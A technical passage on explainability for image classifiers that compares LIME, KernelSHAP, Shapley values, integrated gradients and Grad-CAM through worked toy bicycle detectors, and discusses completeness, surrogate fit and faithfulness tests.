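The coefficients can fail to add up to the score only when at least three parts interact, but the error can then be large. For example, if a detector scores 1 whenever at least 31 of an image's 61 patches are visible, each patch gets a coefficient of about 0.10. The coefficients add up to about 6.3, although the full image scores 1.

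### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Lloyd Shapley found a rule in 1953 that always distributes the exact total. Start from the empty picture, reveal the parts one at a time, and credit each part with the change in score when it appears. Every step begins at the score where the previous one ended, so the credits add up to the score of the full picture minus the score of the empty one. The Shapley value of a part is its average credit over all possible orders. For MIXED there are six:

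| Order of appearance | Part that raises the score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

The frame gets 4/6 = 2/3 and each wheel gets 1/6. For ALL, the last part to appear always gets the credit. Each part comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3.

As a formula, with s for the number of parts in S and d for the number of parts in the image:

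φ_j = sum over all sets S without j of [s! × (d − s − 1)! / d!] × (score with S and j visible − score with only S visible)

The Shapley value averages the same differences as the Banzhaf value but weights them differently. With three parts, there are four differences per part, and Banzhaf gives each a weight of 1/4. Shapley gives 1/3 to the case where both other parts are hidden, 1/3 to the case where both are visible, and 1/6 to each case where only one is visible.

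Of the complete rules for dividing credit, only the Shapley value also meets three other conditions: interchangeable parts get equal attributions, parts that never affect the score get zero, and when two scores are added, their attributions add too. In *Dimensions of Power*, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) checked four rules and found that the Shapley and Owen values are complete, while the Banzhaf value and hiding one part at a time are not. The Owen value first divides the credit among groups chosen in advance and then within each group. Their counterexample for hiding one part at a time is the ALL detector, where hiding any of the three parts reduces the score from 1 to 0. Each part therefore gets an attribution of 1, and the attributions add up to 3 instead of 1.

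KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, gets Shapley values out of LIME's regression. It gives a mask that shows s of the d patches this weight:

weight = (d − 1) / (C(d, s) × s × (d − s))

C(d, s) is the number of masks that show exactly s patches. For the full and empty masks, the formula divides by zero, so both have infinite weight. In practice, this means that the constant must equal the score of the empty mask and the coefficients must add up to the difference between the scores of the full and empty masks. Covert and colleagues show that a weighted regression like LIME's is guaranteed to be complete only if those two masks have infinite weight.

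With three parts, the formula gives all six remaining masks the same weight, so KernelSHAP differs from equal-weight LIME only in its constraints. In a photograph with 72 patches, the weights differ greatly as well. Nearly all the masks LIME draws show between 28 and 44 patches, but together the masks in this range carry only about 10% of KernelSHAP's weight. Masks that show or hide exactly one patch carry about 21%. KernelSHAP also gives a nearly empty picture as much weight as a nearly intact one, whereas LIME's kernel was meant to favour images close to the original.

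Exact Shapley values for 72 patches would take 2⁷² queries, so KernelSHAP uses a sample of masks. It forces the attributions to add up to the correct total at any sample size, even when there are too few samples and the individual values are far off. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) compares estimators on eight datasets. The best method it proposes reduced the error by a factor of up to 6.5 relative to KernelSHAP and up to 3.4 relative to Leverage SHAP, a newer method that solves the same constrained regression with better-chosen samples. KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP both impose the correct total, so a correct total is no evidence that the program has drawn enough masks.

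Faigle and Grabisch (2018), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, proved that every linear rule for dividing credit solves some least-squares problem with linear constraints. Being the "best fit" under the constraint is therefore no reason to prefer Shapley values to another linear rule until someone has justified the weights and the constraints.

### What the sum does to the fit

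For the ALL detector, LIME's surrogate is −1/4 + A/4 + B/4 + C/4. The Shapley values give the formula A/3 + B/3 + C/3, which, unlike LIME's, is right about the complete bicycle and the empty picture. It pays for this on the masks in between:

| Parts visible | Number of masks | True score | LIME's prediction | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
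| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Over the eight masks, the mean squared error is 1/16 (0.063) for LIME and 5/24 (0.208) for the Shapley sum. Always guessing the average score of 1/8 gives an error of 7/64 (0.109), so on this measure the Shapley explanation, although complete, predicts worse than a constant guess.

However, most of that loss comes from requiring the surrogate to be exactly right for both the full bicycle and the empty picture, which fixes the constant at 0. If the three attributions stay at 1/3 but the constant can drop to −3/8, the error falls to 13/192 (0.068), hardly more than LIME's. The attributions still total 1, so they are still complete, although the surrogate now predicts 5/8 for the full bicycle and −3/8 for the empty picture. Completeness alone therefore adds very little error here. But people who read attributions as shares will naturally start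 from the reference score and add them up part by part, which amounts to using the surrogate with the large error.

The table gives R² for all three detectors, calculated over the eight equally weighted masks. The Shapley column uses the sum of the attributions with no free constant.

| Detector | LIME (A, B, C) | Total | R² | Shapley (A, B, C) | Total | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALL | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.43 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | −0.90 |
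| EITHER | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| MIXED | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 5/4 | 0.73 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1 | 0.64 |

Complete attributions also don't guarantee that LIME's surrogate predicts the image's score correctly, or vice versa. For EITHER, the attributions are complete, but the surrogate has a constant of 1/4 and predicts 5/4 for the full picture. For MIXED, the constant is −1/4 and the surrogate predicts the full picture's score exactly, although the attributions add up to 5/4.

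### How much more does the frame matter?

In the MIXED detector, LIME gives the frame three times as much importance as a wheel, and the Shapley values give it four times as much. The difference comes from the one situation in which wheel B affects the score, when the frame is visible and the other wheel is not. Banzhaf gives that situation a weight of 1/4, and Shapley gives it 1/6. The frame affects the score in three of its four situations, whose combined weight is 3/4 under Banzhaf and 2/3 under Shapley.

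Completeness rules out LIME's numbers, which add up to 5/4 instead of 1, but it does not determine how much more important the frame is than a wheel. If a user puts the two wheels in one group, the Owen value divides the score equally between the frame and the wheels and then splits the wheels' half, giving 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Hiding one part at a time gives 1, 0 and 0, because hiding a single wheel does not change the score, and for this detector those numbers also happen to total 1. Three complete explanations of the same score therefore give the frame twice a wheel's importance, four times its importance, or all of the importance.

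### Repairs

The quickest way to make LIME's attributions complete is to multiply them all by the same factor. For MIXED the factor is 4/5, which gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and keeps the ratio of three to one. But the rescaled attributions are no longer the average effects of showing each part, and the factor varies from image to image. A shape cut into six patches needs a factor of about 5.3, which multiplies the sampling noise by the same amount. If positive and negative coefficients nearly cancel, the factor can become very large or negative. Rescaling also breaks linearity, so the attributions for an average of two classifiers no longer equal the average of their attributions.

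Another option is to spread the missing amount equally over the parts. Equal-weight regression does this when the only constraint is the sum, a version that Faigle and Grabisch also trace back to Hammer and Holzman. For three parts, it gives exactly the Shapley values: each part gains 1/12 in ALL, which was missing 1/4, and loses 1/12 in MIXED, which had a surplus. But if ALL's three parts occupy three patches of a 60-patch photograph, the 57 background patches also share the correction. Together they receive nearly a quarter of the score, although they don't affect the detector's output. With KernelSHAP's weights, irrelevant patches get zero.

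A user can also leave the coefficients alone and report the remainder. Game theorists call this the excess, which Covert and colleagues define as the value of a group minus the total assigned to its members. For the full image, LIME's attributions leave an excess of 1/4 for ALL and −1/4 for MIXED. Reporting it takes at most two more queries, one for the full image and one for the reference. The viewer then knows that something is missing, but not where in the image it belongs. Complete attributions have an excess of zero for the full image but usually not for smaller groups. For example, MIXED's frame has a Shapley value of 2/3 but scores 0 when it is the only part visible.

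The most thorough fix is to add interaction terms to the surrogate, such as a coefficient for "B and C both visible". If the surrogate includes every possible interaction, it reproduces every score and its terms add up exactly. But an image with 60 patches has 1,770 pairs, so even a surrogate limited to single patches and pairs has more coefficients than LIME's default 1,000 images can determine without further assumptions.

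Stopping at pairs also leaves the total unrepaired. The best equal-weight formula for ALL with pairs included is

1/8 − (A + B + C)/4 + (A × B + A × C + B × C)/2

R² rises from 0.43 to 0.86, but the terms after the constant still add up to 3/4. With MIXED, R² rises to 0.93 and the total stays at 5/4. The single-part coefficients for ALL have become negative, although no part ever lowers the score. A viewer who wants one number per patch would still need a rule for dividing the pair terms among their members, and so would again have to choose between Banzhaf, Shapley and the other methods.

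### Is the sum worth having?

The main argument for completeness is that it gives attributions a unit. An attribution of 0.2 then means 0.2 of the difference between this image's score and the reference score. Without completeness, a coefficient of 0.03 might belong to a patch that hardly matters or to one of six patches that the classifier needs. The unit also lets readers compare images, if the references are comparable, and say how much of the score the five highlighted patches account for. Covert and colleagues prefer the Shapley value largely for this reason. They argue that the Banzhaf value describes each part's contribution in detail but does not divide the score among the parts.

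Interacting parts may have no natural shares of the score. Hiding any one part of the bicycle removes ALL's entire score, so "each part is worth 1" is true when parts are hidden one at a time. The Shapley values instead divide the score into thirds by convention. They give the same thirds for a very different detector, one that scores (A + B + C)/3 and loses only a third of its score when a part is hidden. LIME gives each part 1/3 for that detector but only 1/4 for ALL, so its incomplete total for ALL keeps some evidence of the interaction that the Shapley values remove.

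An explanation can satisfy completeness while assigning zero to every part, even when the score depends on all of them. Naudot and colleagues construct a score that is 1 when only the first of three parts is visible, 1 when only the other two are visible, and 0 in all other cases. The full and empty pictures both score 0, and all three Shapley values are 0, so the values add up to the difference between the two scores. If revealing a part never lowers the score, this can happen only when the score is always 0, but revealing a part may lower a real classifier's score.

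Superpixels raise a further problem because the number of parts depends on the segmentation. The Banzhaf value satisfies 2-efficiency, which means that when two patches merge, the new patch gets the sum of their old values. When the two wheels in ALL become a single patch, its Banzhaf value is 1/2, the sum of their earlier values of 1/4 each. The wheels' Shapley values sum to 2/3 before the merger, but the merged patch gets only 1/2. Witter and colleagues suggest that 2-efficiency may be desirable when players interact. However, the property applies only to mergers of two patches and constrains only the merged patch's value. In this merger, the frame's Banzhaf value doubles from 1/4 to 1/2 even though the frame itself is unchanged.

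Completeness can also reduce stability, at least on one measure. Lin and colleagues studied how far attributions can move when the scores of the masked images change. If the change is measured by its overall size across all masks, the Banzhaf value is the most stable of the rules that treat parts symmetrically and keep each attribution between the part's smallest and largest effect. The Shapley value is the most stable of the complete rules that keep attributions within this range, but it is less stable than Banzhaf. For 72 patches, their formulas give a worst-case amplification of about 0.17 for Shapley and practically zero for Banzhaf. Completeness also excludes some very unstable rules, since the least stable of these complete rules has an amplification of about 2, compared with 8.5 for hiding one patch at a time. If every score may instead change by up to some fixed amount, their bound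 is the same for Shapley and Banzhaf.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau object that completeness is too restrictive. On smooth models, any method that satisfies completeness and linearity and gives irrelevant features zero must produce values close to the gradient multiplied by the distance from the reference. The more nearly linear the model, the less these methods can differ. They propose keeping linearity and dropping the other two requirements. In its simplest form, their replacement gives each feature the average score over all values of the other features. If a classifier always returned 0.4, every feature would therefore get 0.4, even though none affects the score.

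Their theorem tightly constrains explanations only when a model is close to linear, where the sensible methods mostly agree anyway. When interactions are strong, the axioms still allow very different explanations. The Shapley and Owen values satisfy all three, yet one makes MIXED's frame four times as important as a wheel and the other only twice as important. Completeness is therefore a reasonable demand when someone needs to compare amounts, as long as the explanation also states the reference and the surrogate fit. The fit distinguishes the two detectors whose parts are each credited with a third, because the formula A/3 + B/3 + C/3 has an R² of 1 for the detector that averages its parts and −0.90 for the one that needs them all.

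## Gradient methods beside local surrogates

LIME and KernelSHAP use only a classifier's scores, whereas gradient methods use slopes calculated inside the network. Both kinds of method produce heatmaps, but the colours represent different quantities.

### What each number measures

In the formulas below, F is the class score, x is the image and x_i is one of its pixels. The plain gradient is the slope of the score at the image itself:

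gradient of pixel i = ∂F/∂x_i

A gradient of 0.3 means that brightening the pixel by 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.003. This is a rate, so the pixels' gradients do not add up to any part of the score. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value gives an amount, which is how much the score would change if the pixel were darkened to black and the slope stayed the same. These amounts are complete only if F is linear.

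The slope can be tiny even when a feature matters a lot. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a score with one feature, F = 1 − e^(−5x). Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the score by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. This flattening is called saturation, and probabilities are prone to it. When a class already has a probability of 0.99, a small rise in its logit raises the probability by only about a hundredth as much. Explaining the logit instead of the probability avoids this source of saturation.

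Integrated gradients uses many slopes. It moves in a straight line from a reference image x′, such as a black or blurred picture, to the real image:

attribution of pixel i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂F/∂x_i along the line

At each small step along the line, the score changes by the sum over all pixels of the pixel's slope times its change. Adding up the steps gives F(x) − F(x′), so the attributions are complete. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, explain how integrated gradients relates to the Shapley value, which averages over many paths that each switch on one feature at a time. Integrated gradients instead uses a single path on which all the features change together.

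In practice, a program takes a limited number of steps. For Sarpong and Commey's score, 20 steps with the slope measured at the end of each give 0.874 instead of 0.993. The user can tell from the shortfall that 20 steps are too few. KernelSHAP forces its values to add up to the required total, so its users can't make the same check.

Grad-CAM calculates slopes at a layer inside the network, usually the last convolutional one. That layer contains a stack of feature maps, each a coarse grid that records where in the picture one learned pattern occurs. Writing A_k for feature map k, Grad-CAM computes:

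weight of map k = average of ∂F/∂A_k over all grid positions

value at a position = max(0, sum over all maps of weight × A_k at that position)

A high value at a position means that patterns active there would raise the score if they were stronger. Taking the maximum with zero removes evidence against the class. Grad-CAM then stretches the grid over the picture, so each value in a 7 × 7 grid corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. The values do not add up to the score.

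Guided backpropagation changes the gradient calculation at the network's ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The ordinary calculation runs backwards from the score and passes a signal through a ReLU only if the unit's input was positive. Guided backpropagation also requires the signal itself to be positive. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that it can therefore miss features that count against the class. Its output is generally not the slope of the score, and a value of 0.3 is hard to interpret.

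Hiding one part of an image at a time requires no gradients. This method measures the effect of a large change, but it always starts from the complete image.

### One wheel is enough

The EITHER detector scores 1 if at least one of the bicycle's two wheels is visible. Calculating gradients also requires a score for partly visible wheels. Let b and c be the brightness of the wheels, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (fully visible), and let the score be min(1, b + c). This equals the EITHER score on every mask. In the complete picture, b + c is 2, twice the value needed for a score of 1.

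Dimming one wheel slightly leaves the sum above 1, so both gradients are 0. Hiding one wheel completely leaves a sum of exactly 1, so the score doesn't change and both attributions are again 0.

Integrated gradients from a black image brightens both wheels together. When both have brightness t, the score is min(1, 2t). The slope for each wheel is 1 until t reaches 1/2 and 0 after that, so each wheel's attribution is the average, 1/2. The Shapley value is also 1/2, because the first wheel to appear gets all the credit and each wheel comes first in half of the orders. Wide-kernel LIME gives 1/2 as well, because showing a wheel raises the score by 1 only in the half of the masks that hide the other wheel.

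| Method | B | C | Question it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | Would dimming this wheel slightly change the score? |
| Hiding one part at a time | 0 | 0 | Would the score fall without this wheel? |
| Integrated gradients from black | 1/2 | 1/2 | How much of the score came from this wheel as the whole picture brightened? |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | How much does this wheel add, on average, when parts appear in random order? |
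| LIME with a wide kernel | 1/2 | 1/2 | How much does this wheel add, on average, when random parts are hidden? |

Each of these numbers is correct for its own question. A developer who wants to know whether the detector still works with one wheel covered needs the 0 from hiding one part at a time. But the zeros don't mean that the wheels are irrelevant, since hiding both reduces the score from 1 to 0.

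The result for guided backpropagation depends partly on how the network computes the score. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate saturation with essentially this detector, computed as 1 − max(0, 1 − b − c), and guided backpropagation gives both wheels 0. The same score can also be computed as max(0, b + c) − max(0, b + c − 1). Guided backpropagation then keeps the positive signal through the first ReLU and discards the negative signal through the second, so each wheel gets 1. The two networks give the same score for every possible image, and the plain gradient is 0 in both.

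Grad-CAM can saturate too. If the last convolutional layer records the brightness of the wheels and the network then caps the sum at 1, every slope at that layer is 0 when the sum exceeds 1, so the heatmap is blank.

Integrated gradients gives 1/2 only because the reference is black. If the reference is a blurred picture in which each wheel still has a brightness of 1/2, the detector already scores 1 there. The attributions are then 0 and 0, which is complete because the photograph and the reference have the same score. With a black reference, however, any black pixel in the photograph equals its reference and gets an attribution of 0, as the black toucan does under LIME. Sarpong and Commey consider black almost always the wrong choice for images and prefer a blurred picture or the average image. The EITHER detector shows that a blurred reference also needs checking, starting with the detector's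 score on it.

### Scores between hidden and visible

LIME and KernelSHAP use only images in which each patch is either fully visible or fully replaced. Integrated gradients uses the partly faded images in between, and two classifiers that agree on every masked image can differ on these faded ones.

When a score is a sum of products in which no part is multiplied by itself, wide-kernel LIME gives the plain gradient halfway between the empty and full pictures, and the Shapley value is the integrated gradient. For example, MIXED's score is a × (b + c − b × c), where a is the brightness of the frame and b and c are the brightnesses of the wheels. The gradient for the frame is b + c − b × c. With every part at 1/2, this gradient is 3/4, which is the frame's coefficient in wide-kernel LIME. Its average over the path from the empty picture to the full one is 2/3, the frame's Shapley value. For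 each wheel, the same calculations give a LIME coefficient of 1/4 and a Shapley value of 1/6.

The connection does not hold for other formulas. EITHER can also be written as max(b, c), which agrees with the detector on every mask. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that integrated gradients does not exist for this function when b and c are equal along the whole path, because a maximum has no slope where its inputs tie. Even without a tie, the method can give nearly identical wheels very different attributions. Suppose wheel B has a brightness of 1 and wheel C has 0.99. B is brighter at every point on the path from black, so B gets 1 and C gets 0. If C were slightly brighter than B, the attributions would be reversed. The Shapley values are 0.505 and 0.495, which describe the two wheels far more sensibly. Many image networks contain layers that take a maximum, so the problem is not limited to toy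 detectors.

### How closely LIME matches integrated gradients

For a linear classifier, LIME and integrated gradients agree exactly if integrated gradients uses the fully masked image as its baseline. Each pixel's weight in LIME's coefficient formula is also the classifier's gradient with respect to that pixel, so a patch's coefficient equals the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients.

Garreau and Mardaoui tested how far the match extends to real networks, using 1,000 tiny pictures from the ten-category CIFAR-10 dataset and 1,000 larger photographs from the ImageNet challenge. They averaged the gradients over 20 steps between each image and its fully masked version, multiplied them by the pixel differences and added up the results within each superpixel. They then compared the five superpixels with the largest positive totals to LIME's top five.

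They measure overlap as the number of patches on both lists divided by the number of distinct patches across the two. Two lists of five patches have an overlap of 0.67 if they share four, 0.43 if they share three and 0.25 if they share two. Picking five patches at random from 60, the average number per image, would give about 0.05.

| Network | Images | Layers | Overlap of top five |
|---|---|---|---|
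| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.99 |
| VGG-style, one block | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.81 |
| VGG-style, two blocks | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.75 |
| VGG-style, three blocks | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 88 | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 121 | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 159 | 0.35 |

For InceptionV3, the two methods typically shared two or three of their five patches, which is well above chance. Garreau and Mardaoui report that the differing patches were often close together. But the sizes of the coefficients differed considerably, so the methods agreed less on how much each patch matters.

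The match weakens because the two methods evaluate the classifier on different images. All the patches fade at the same rate along the path of integrated gradients, while LIME's images have about half the patches intact and the rest completely replaced. This difference doesn't matter for a linear classifier, because each pixel's slope is the same in every image. In a deep network the slopes change from one image to another, so their averages over the two sets need not match.

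Taimeskhanov and Garreau's theorem relates complete methods to the gradient. The possible gap between them grows with the number of features and with the model's curvature, meaning how quickly its slopes change. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, which isn't complete, but curvature makes LIME differ from integrated gradients in much the same way.

The number of parameters does not explain the decline, since the 12-layer network on CIFAR-10 had about half as many as the 4-layer one and still showed less overlap. Depth is a likelier cause, but the deeper networks were also more accurate, and the ImageNet photographs were larger and more varied, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of depth. Some of the disagreement may also come from LIME's random masks, because two runs of LIME do not always choose the same patches.

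These network designs date from 2018 or earlier and none is a transformer, so the figures may not apply to current classifiers. The figures also do not show which method is better, a question Garreau and Mardaoui left open.

### Access, resolution and cost

| Method | Complete? | Access needed | Resolution | Reference | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | No | Gradients | Pixel | None | 1 gradient |
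| Integrated gradients | Yes, given enough steps | Gradients | Pixel | Starting image | About 20 gradients or more |
| Grad-CAM | No | Gradients and activations of one layer | Grid, often 7 × 7 | None | 1 gradient |
| Guided backpropagation | No | A modified backward pass | Pixel | None | 1 backward pass |
| Hiding one part at a time | No | Scores only | Chosen part | Replacement | 1 query per part, plus 1 |
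| LIME | Not in general | Scores only | Superpixel | Replacement | 1,000 queries |

LIME and hiding one part at a time are the only methods in the table that work when a company provides a classifier's scores but not the network. They are also the only ones that suit models without useful gradients. For example, a random forest combines many decision trees, so its score is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Integrated gradients therefore gives every pixel 0, while LIME works as usual.

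If a gradient takes about as long as a query, integrated gradients with 20 steps should be about 50 times faster than LIME with 1,000 masks. In a benchmark of 13 methods on eight networks, Nishankar and colleagues measured a much smaller difference, with integrated gradients taking 480 milliseconds and LIME 1,488. Grad-CAM took 27 milliseconds. Sliding a small mask across the whole picture took 11 seconds, though hiding 60 superpixels one at a time would need only 61 queries. SmoothGrad took 21 milliseconds and a single plain gradient 32, even though SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, so small differences in these timings mean little.

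Attributions for single pixels tend to look like noise, which limits the advantage of pixel resolution. XRAI therefore splits the image into regions, adds up the integrated gradients in each and divides the sum by the region's area. The sums are still complete, but dividing by area turns them into averages per pixel, so a large region can rank below a small one that contributed less to the score.

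### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides the image into a grid of patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them. LIME works as before because it only uses the model's scores. The formulas for plain and integrated gradients also stay the same. Grad-CAM needs some adaptation because a standard transformer has no convolutional feature maps.

Nishankar and colleagues arranged the transformer's internal values for each patch into a grid and treated them as feature maps. The choice of layer matters more than in older networks. In the original vision transformer, the score depends only on the final values of an extra "class token" that has gathered information from the patches. The patches' final values don't affect the score, so their gradients are 0 and Grad-CAM would be blank. Nishankar and colleagues therefore used the values at the start of the last block.

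Even then, Grad-CAM's results depended on the type of transformer. The researchers measured the share of each heatmap's total that lay inside the exact outline of the object, where a random map would score 0.18. Grad-CAM scored 0.58 on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 0.56 on a standard transformer, but only 0.27 on EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation. The researchers attribute the drop to the way linear attention spreads information across the whole grid, which leaves the final layer with less detail about location. A low score does not prove that a heatmap is wrong, because a classifier may legitimately use the background, but it does show that Grad-CAM's reputation on convolutional networks is a poor guide to its performance on this kind of transformer.

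The methods' stability also changed. Nishankar and colleagues altered each image slightly and measured how much the heatmap changed, so lower values mean greater stability.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| LIME | 1.31 | 1.68 |

The plain gradient was the most stable of the three on ResNet-50 and the least stable on the transformer. These averages come from a single random seed, and a few extreme images can inflate them. Before scoring the heatmaps, Nishankar and colleagues removed the signs of the attributions and rescaled every map to the range 0 to 1. Their benchmark therefore compares the patterns in the maps and cannot test whether the sizes of the attributions are right.

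### Stating the choices

Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy, published in July 2026, traces the differences between attribution methods to five choices:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
- which reference the method uses
- which path it takes from the reference to the image
- which altered images it samples
- what quantity it passes back through the network, and by what rule

They argue that a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the model only if the methods share these choices. The disagreement over EITHER's wheels, 0 versus 1/2, comes entirely from the methods. Garreau and Mardaoui's comparison comes closer to this standard than most, because LIME and integrated gradients used the same patches, the same class score and the same fully masked picture. The two methods differed mainly in which images they examined between the original and the fully masked picture.

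Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. Three items cover the question: the model and score; what counts as a feature and how the display treats the numbers; and the reference. Four cover the method: how it represents absent features; its path or sampling plan; the mathematical requirements it satisfies; and its number of samples or steps and any random seeds. The last three cover the evidence: whether the explanation changes when the network's weights are randomised; how it scores on faithfulness and stability; and which known problems apply.

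Their example for an image classifier explains the logit of ResNet-50's predicted class at the pixel level, using a heavily blurred reference and 200 steps. Comparing the result with a run of 2,000 steps puts the error below 1%.

A similar entry for LIME would list the segmentation algorithm, the replacement, the probability of showing each patch, the kernel width, the number of masks and the seed. The checklist asks for at least one measure of faithfulness, but surrogate fit is not among the several it names. A study of a surrogate method could therefore complete all ten items without reporting that its linear formula fits poorly, as LIME's does for the ALL detector (R² = 0.43).

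## Faithfulness: what it requires, and whether completeness secures it

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the classifier's behaviour on the image being explained. That behaviour includes its scores on all the altered versions of the image that a user might ask about, whereas completeness involves only the scores of the image and the reference. Attributions can therefore have the right total and still mislead the user about how the classifier works.

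### Plausibility, accuracy and stability

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. For the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, a heatmap of the wolf's face would be plausible but unfaithful.

Faithfulness also differs from accuracy, which is how often the classifier is right. A surrogate can match a network closely without capturing what makes the network accurate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to regression networks, which predict a quantity instead of a class. Some surrogates reproduced the network's outputs well but lost its predictive advantage over simpler models. In several cases, they predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on those data.

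Stability does not guarantee faithfulness either. *ABLE* (2025), which proposes a new way to build local surrogates, lists stability and fidelity to the model as separate requirements.

Faithfulness and stability can conflict. When two features carry nearly the same information, training can produce equally good models that rely on different ones. A faithful ranking of features must then differ between these models, so it cannot be stable across them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves on this basis that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in such cases. The paper uses "complete" in a different sense from this report, since a ranking has no values to add up.

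### Three choices behind every test

An explanation can be accurate only if its intended meaning is clear, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that the usual formats leave that meaning unclear. A list of five patches can mean that the score depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. A set of attributions can predict how the score will change when each patch is removed, or only rank the patches.

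A test of faithfulness therefore has to settle three things:

- **Comparisons:** which altered images the tester compares with the original.
- **Assessment:** which response of the score counts in the explanation's favour.
- **Aggregation:** how the tester combines the results into one number.

Surrogate fit follows this pattern. The comparisons are LIME's random masks, the assessment is the squared difference between the surrogate's prediction and the classifier's score, and the aggregation is a weighted average. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published criteria in the same form. Some test whether the attributions predict changes in the score, some whether disturbing the important features changes the score, and some whether those features can maintain the score on their own.

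They conclude that the criteria measure different quantities, so better measurement would not bring them into agreement. All eight use the model's scores to test an explanation, but they are based on different interpretations of what the explanation means. The tester has to choose the interpretation that suits the explanation's purpose. A customer whose photograph a marketplace has rejected may want to know whether the photograph would have passed without a certain region. A developer looking for shortcuts may ask whether snow alone is enough for the model to classify an image as "wolf". Their framework covers only tests that alter the input of a fixed model, so it leaves out tests that involve retraining the model without certain features.

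### Keeping the named parts or removing them

The developer's question is about sufficiency and the customer's is about comprehensiveness. Researchers first used both measures on text, where the tester deletes words instead of hiding patches. For a set of named parts:

sufficiency gap = score of the full image − score with only the named parts visible

comprehensiveness = score of the full image − score with the named parts hidden

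A low sufficiency gap means the named parts nearly reproduce the score by themselves. High comprehensiveness means removing those parts lowers the score a lot.

The toy detectors show how the two can conflict. EITHER needs at least one of the bicycle's wheels (B or C), ALL needs the frame (A) and both wheels, and MIXED needs the frame and at least one wheel.

| Detector | Named parts | Score with only these | Score without these | Sufficient? | Comprehensive? |
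|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EITHER | B | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| ALL | A | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| MIXED | A | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| MIXED | A and B | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

Naming one wheel for EITHER is sufficient but not comprehensive, because the other wheel alone produces the same output. Naming the frame for ALL is comprehensive but not sufficient, because the frame doesn't produce the output without the wheels. Each explanation is therefore true only if we read it as a claim about the property it has, sufficiency for the wheel and comprehensiveness for the frame.

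Hiding the named parts of an image is the same as keeping only the others, so the comprehensiveness of a set of parts equals the sufficiency gap of everything outside it. A set therefore fails the comprehensiveness test when the rest of the image is enough to produce the score.

An explanation that includes the whole image passes both tests whenever the empty image scores low, so the tests are useful only if we limit the number of parts an explanation can include. Passing both tests also doesn't mean that every included part is necessary. For example, the frame and wheel B pass for MIXED, but so would the frame and wheel C.

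With more parts, different criteria can prefer different explanations even when the model is well behaved. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four features whose score never falls when a feature is added. With its scores rescaled so that the full input gets 1, removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Features 1 and 2 therefore look like the best pair to name, but the table shows that they are not.

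| Named pair | Score with only this pair | Score without this pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Of these pairs, features 2 and 3 are best for sufficiency, and features 3 and 4 are best for comprehensiveness. The pair with the largest individual effects ranks last on both measures.

Some researchers try to satisfy both sufficiency and necessity. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) combines the two and relates the combined approach to Shapley values. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) divide an image into sufficient and necessary parts using only the classifier's outputs, which takes about 6 seconds per image on a ResNet50. They call an explanation "1-complete" if the classifier gives it the same confidence as the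 original image. This amounts to a sufficiency gap of zero and doesn't involve summing attributions.

### Two opposite detectors with the same attributions

A program can easily produce complete attributions without learning anything about the parts. If a photograph with 60 patches scores 0.83 and its reference scores 0.10, the program can give every patch 0.73/60, or about 0.012. These attributions are complete, and they would be the same for any classifier that gives those two scores.

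Shapley values use far more information, but they can still be identical for detectors that behave very differently. Suppose a fourth detector, ANY, scores 1 if at least one of the three parts is visible. When the parts appear one at a time, the first always raises the score from 0 to 1. Each part comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3. In ALL, the last part raises the score, and each part comes last in a third of the orders, so each also gets 1/3.

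| | ALL | ANY |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| LIME coefficients, wide kernel | 1/4 each | 1/4 each |
| Surrogate fit (R²) | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Score without A | 0 | 1 |
| Score with only A | 0 | 1 |

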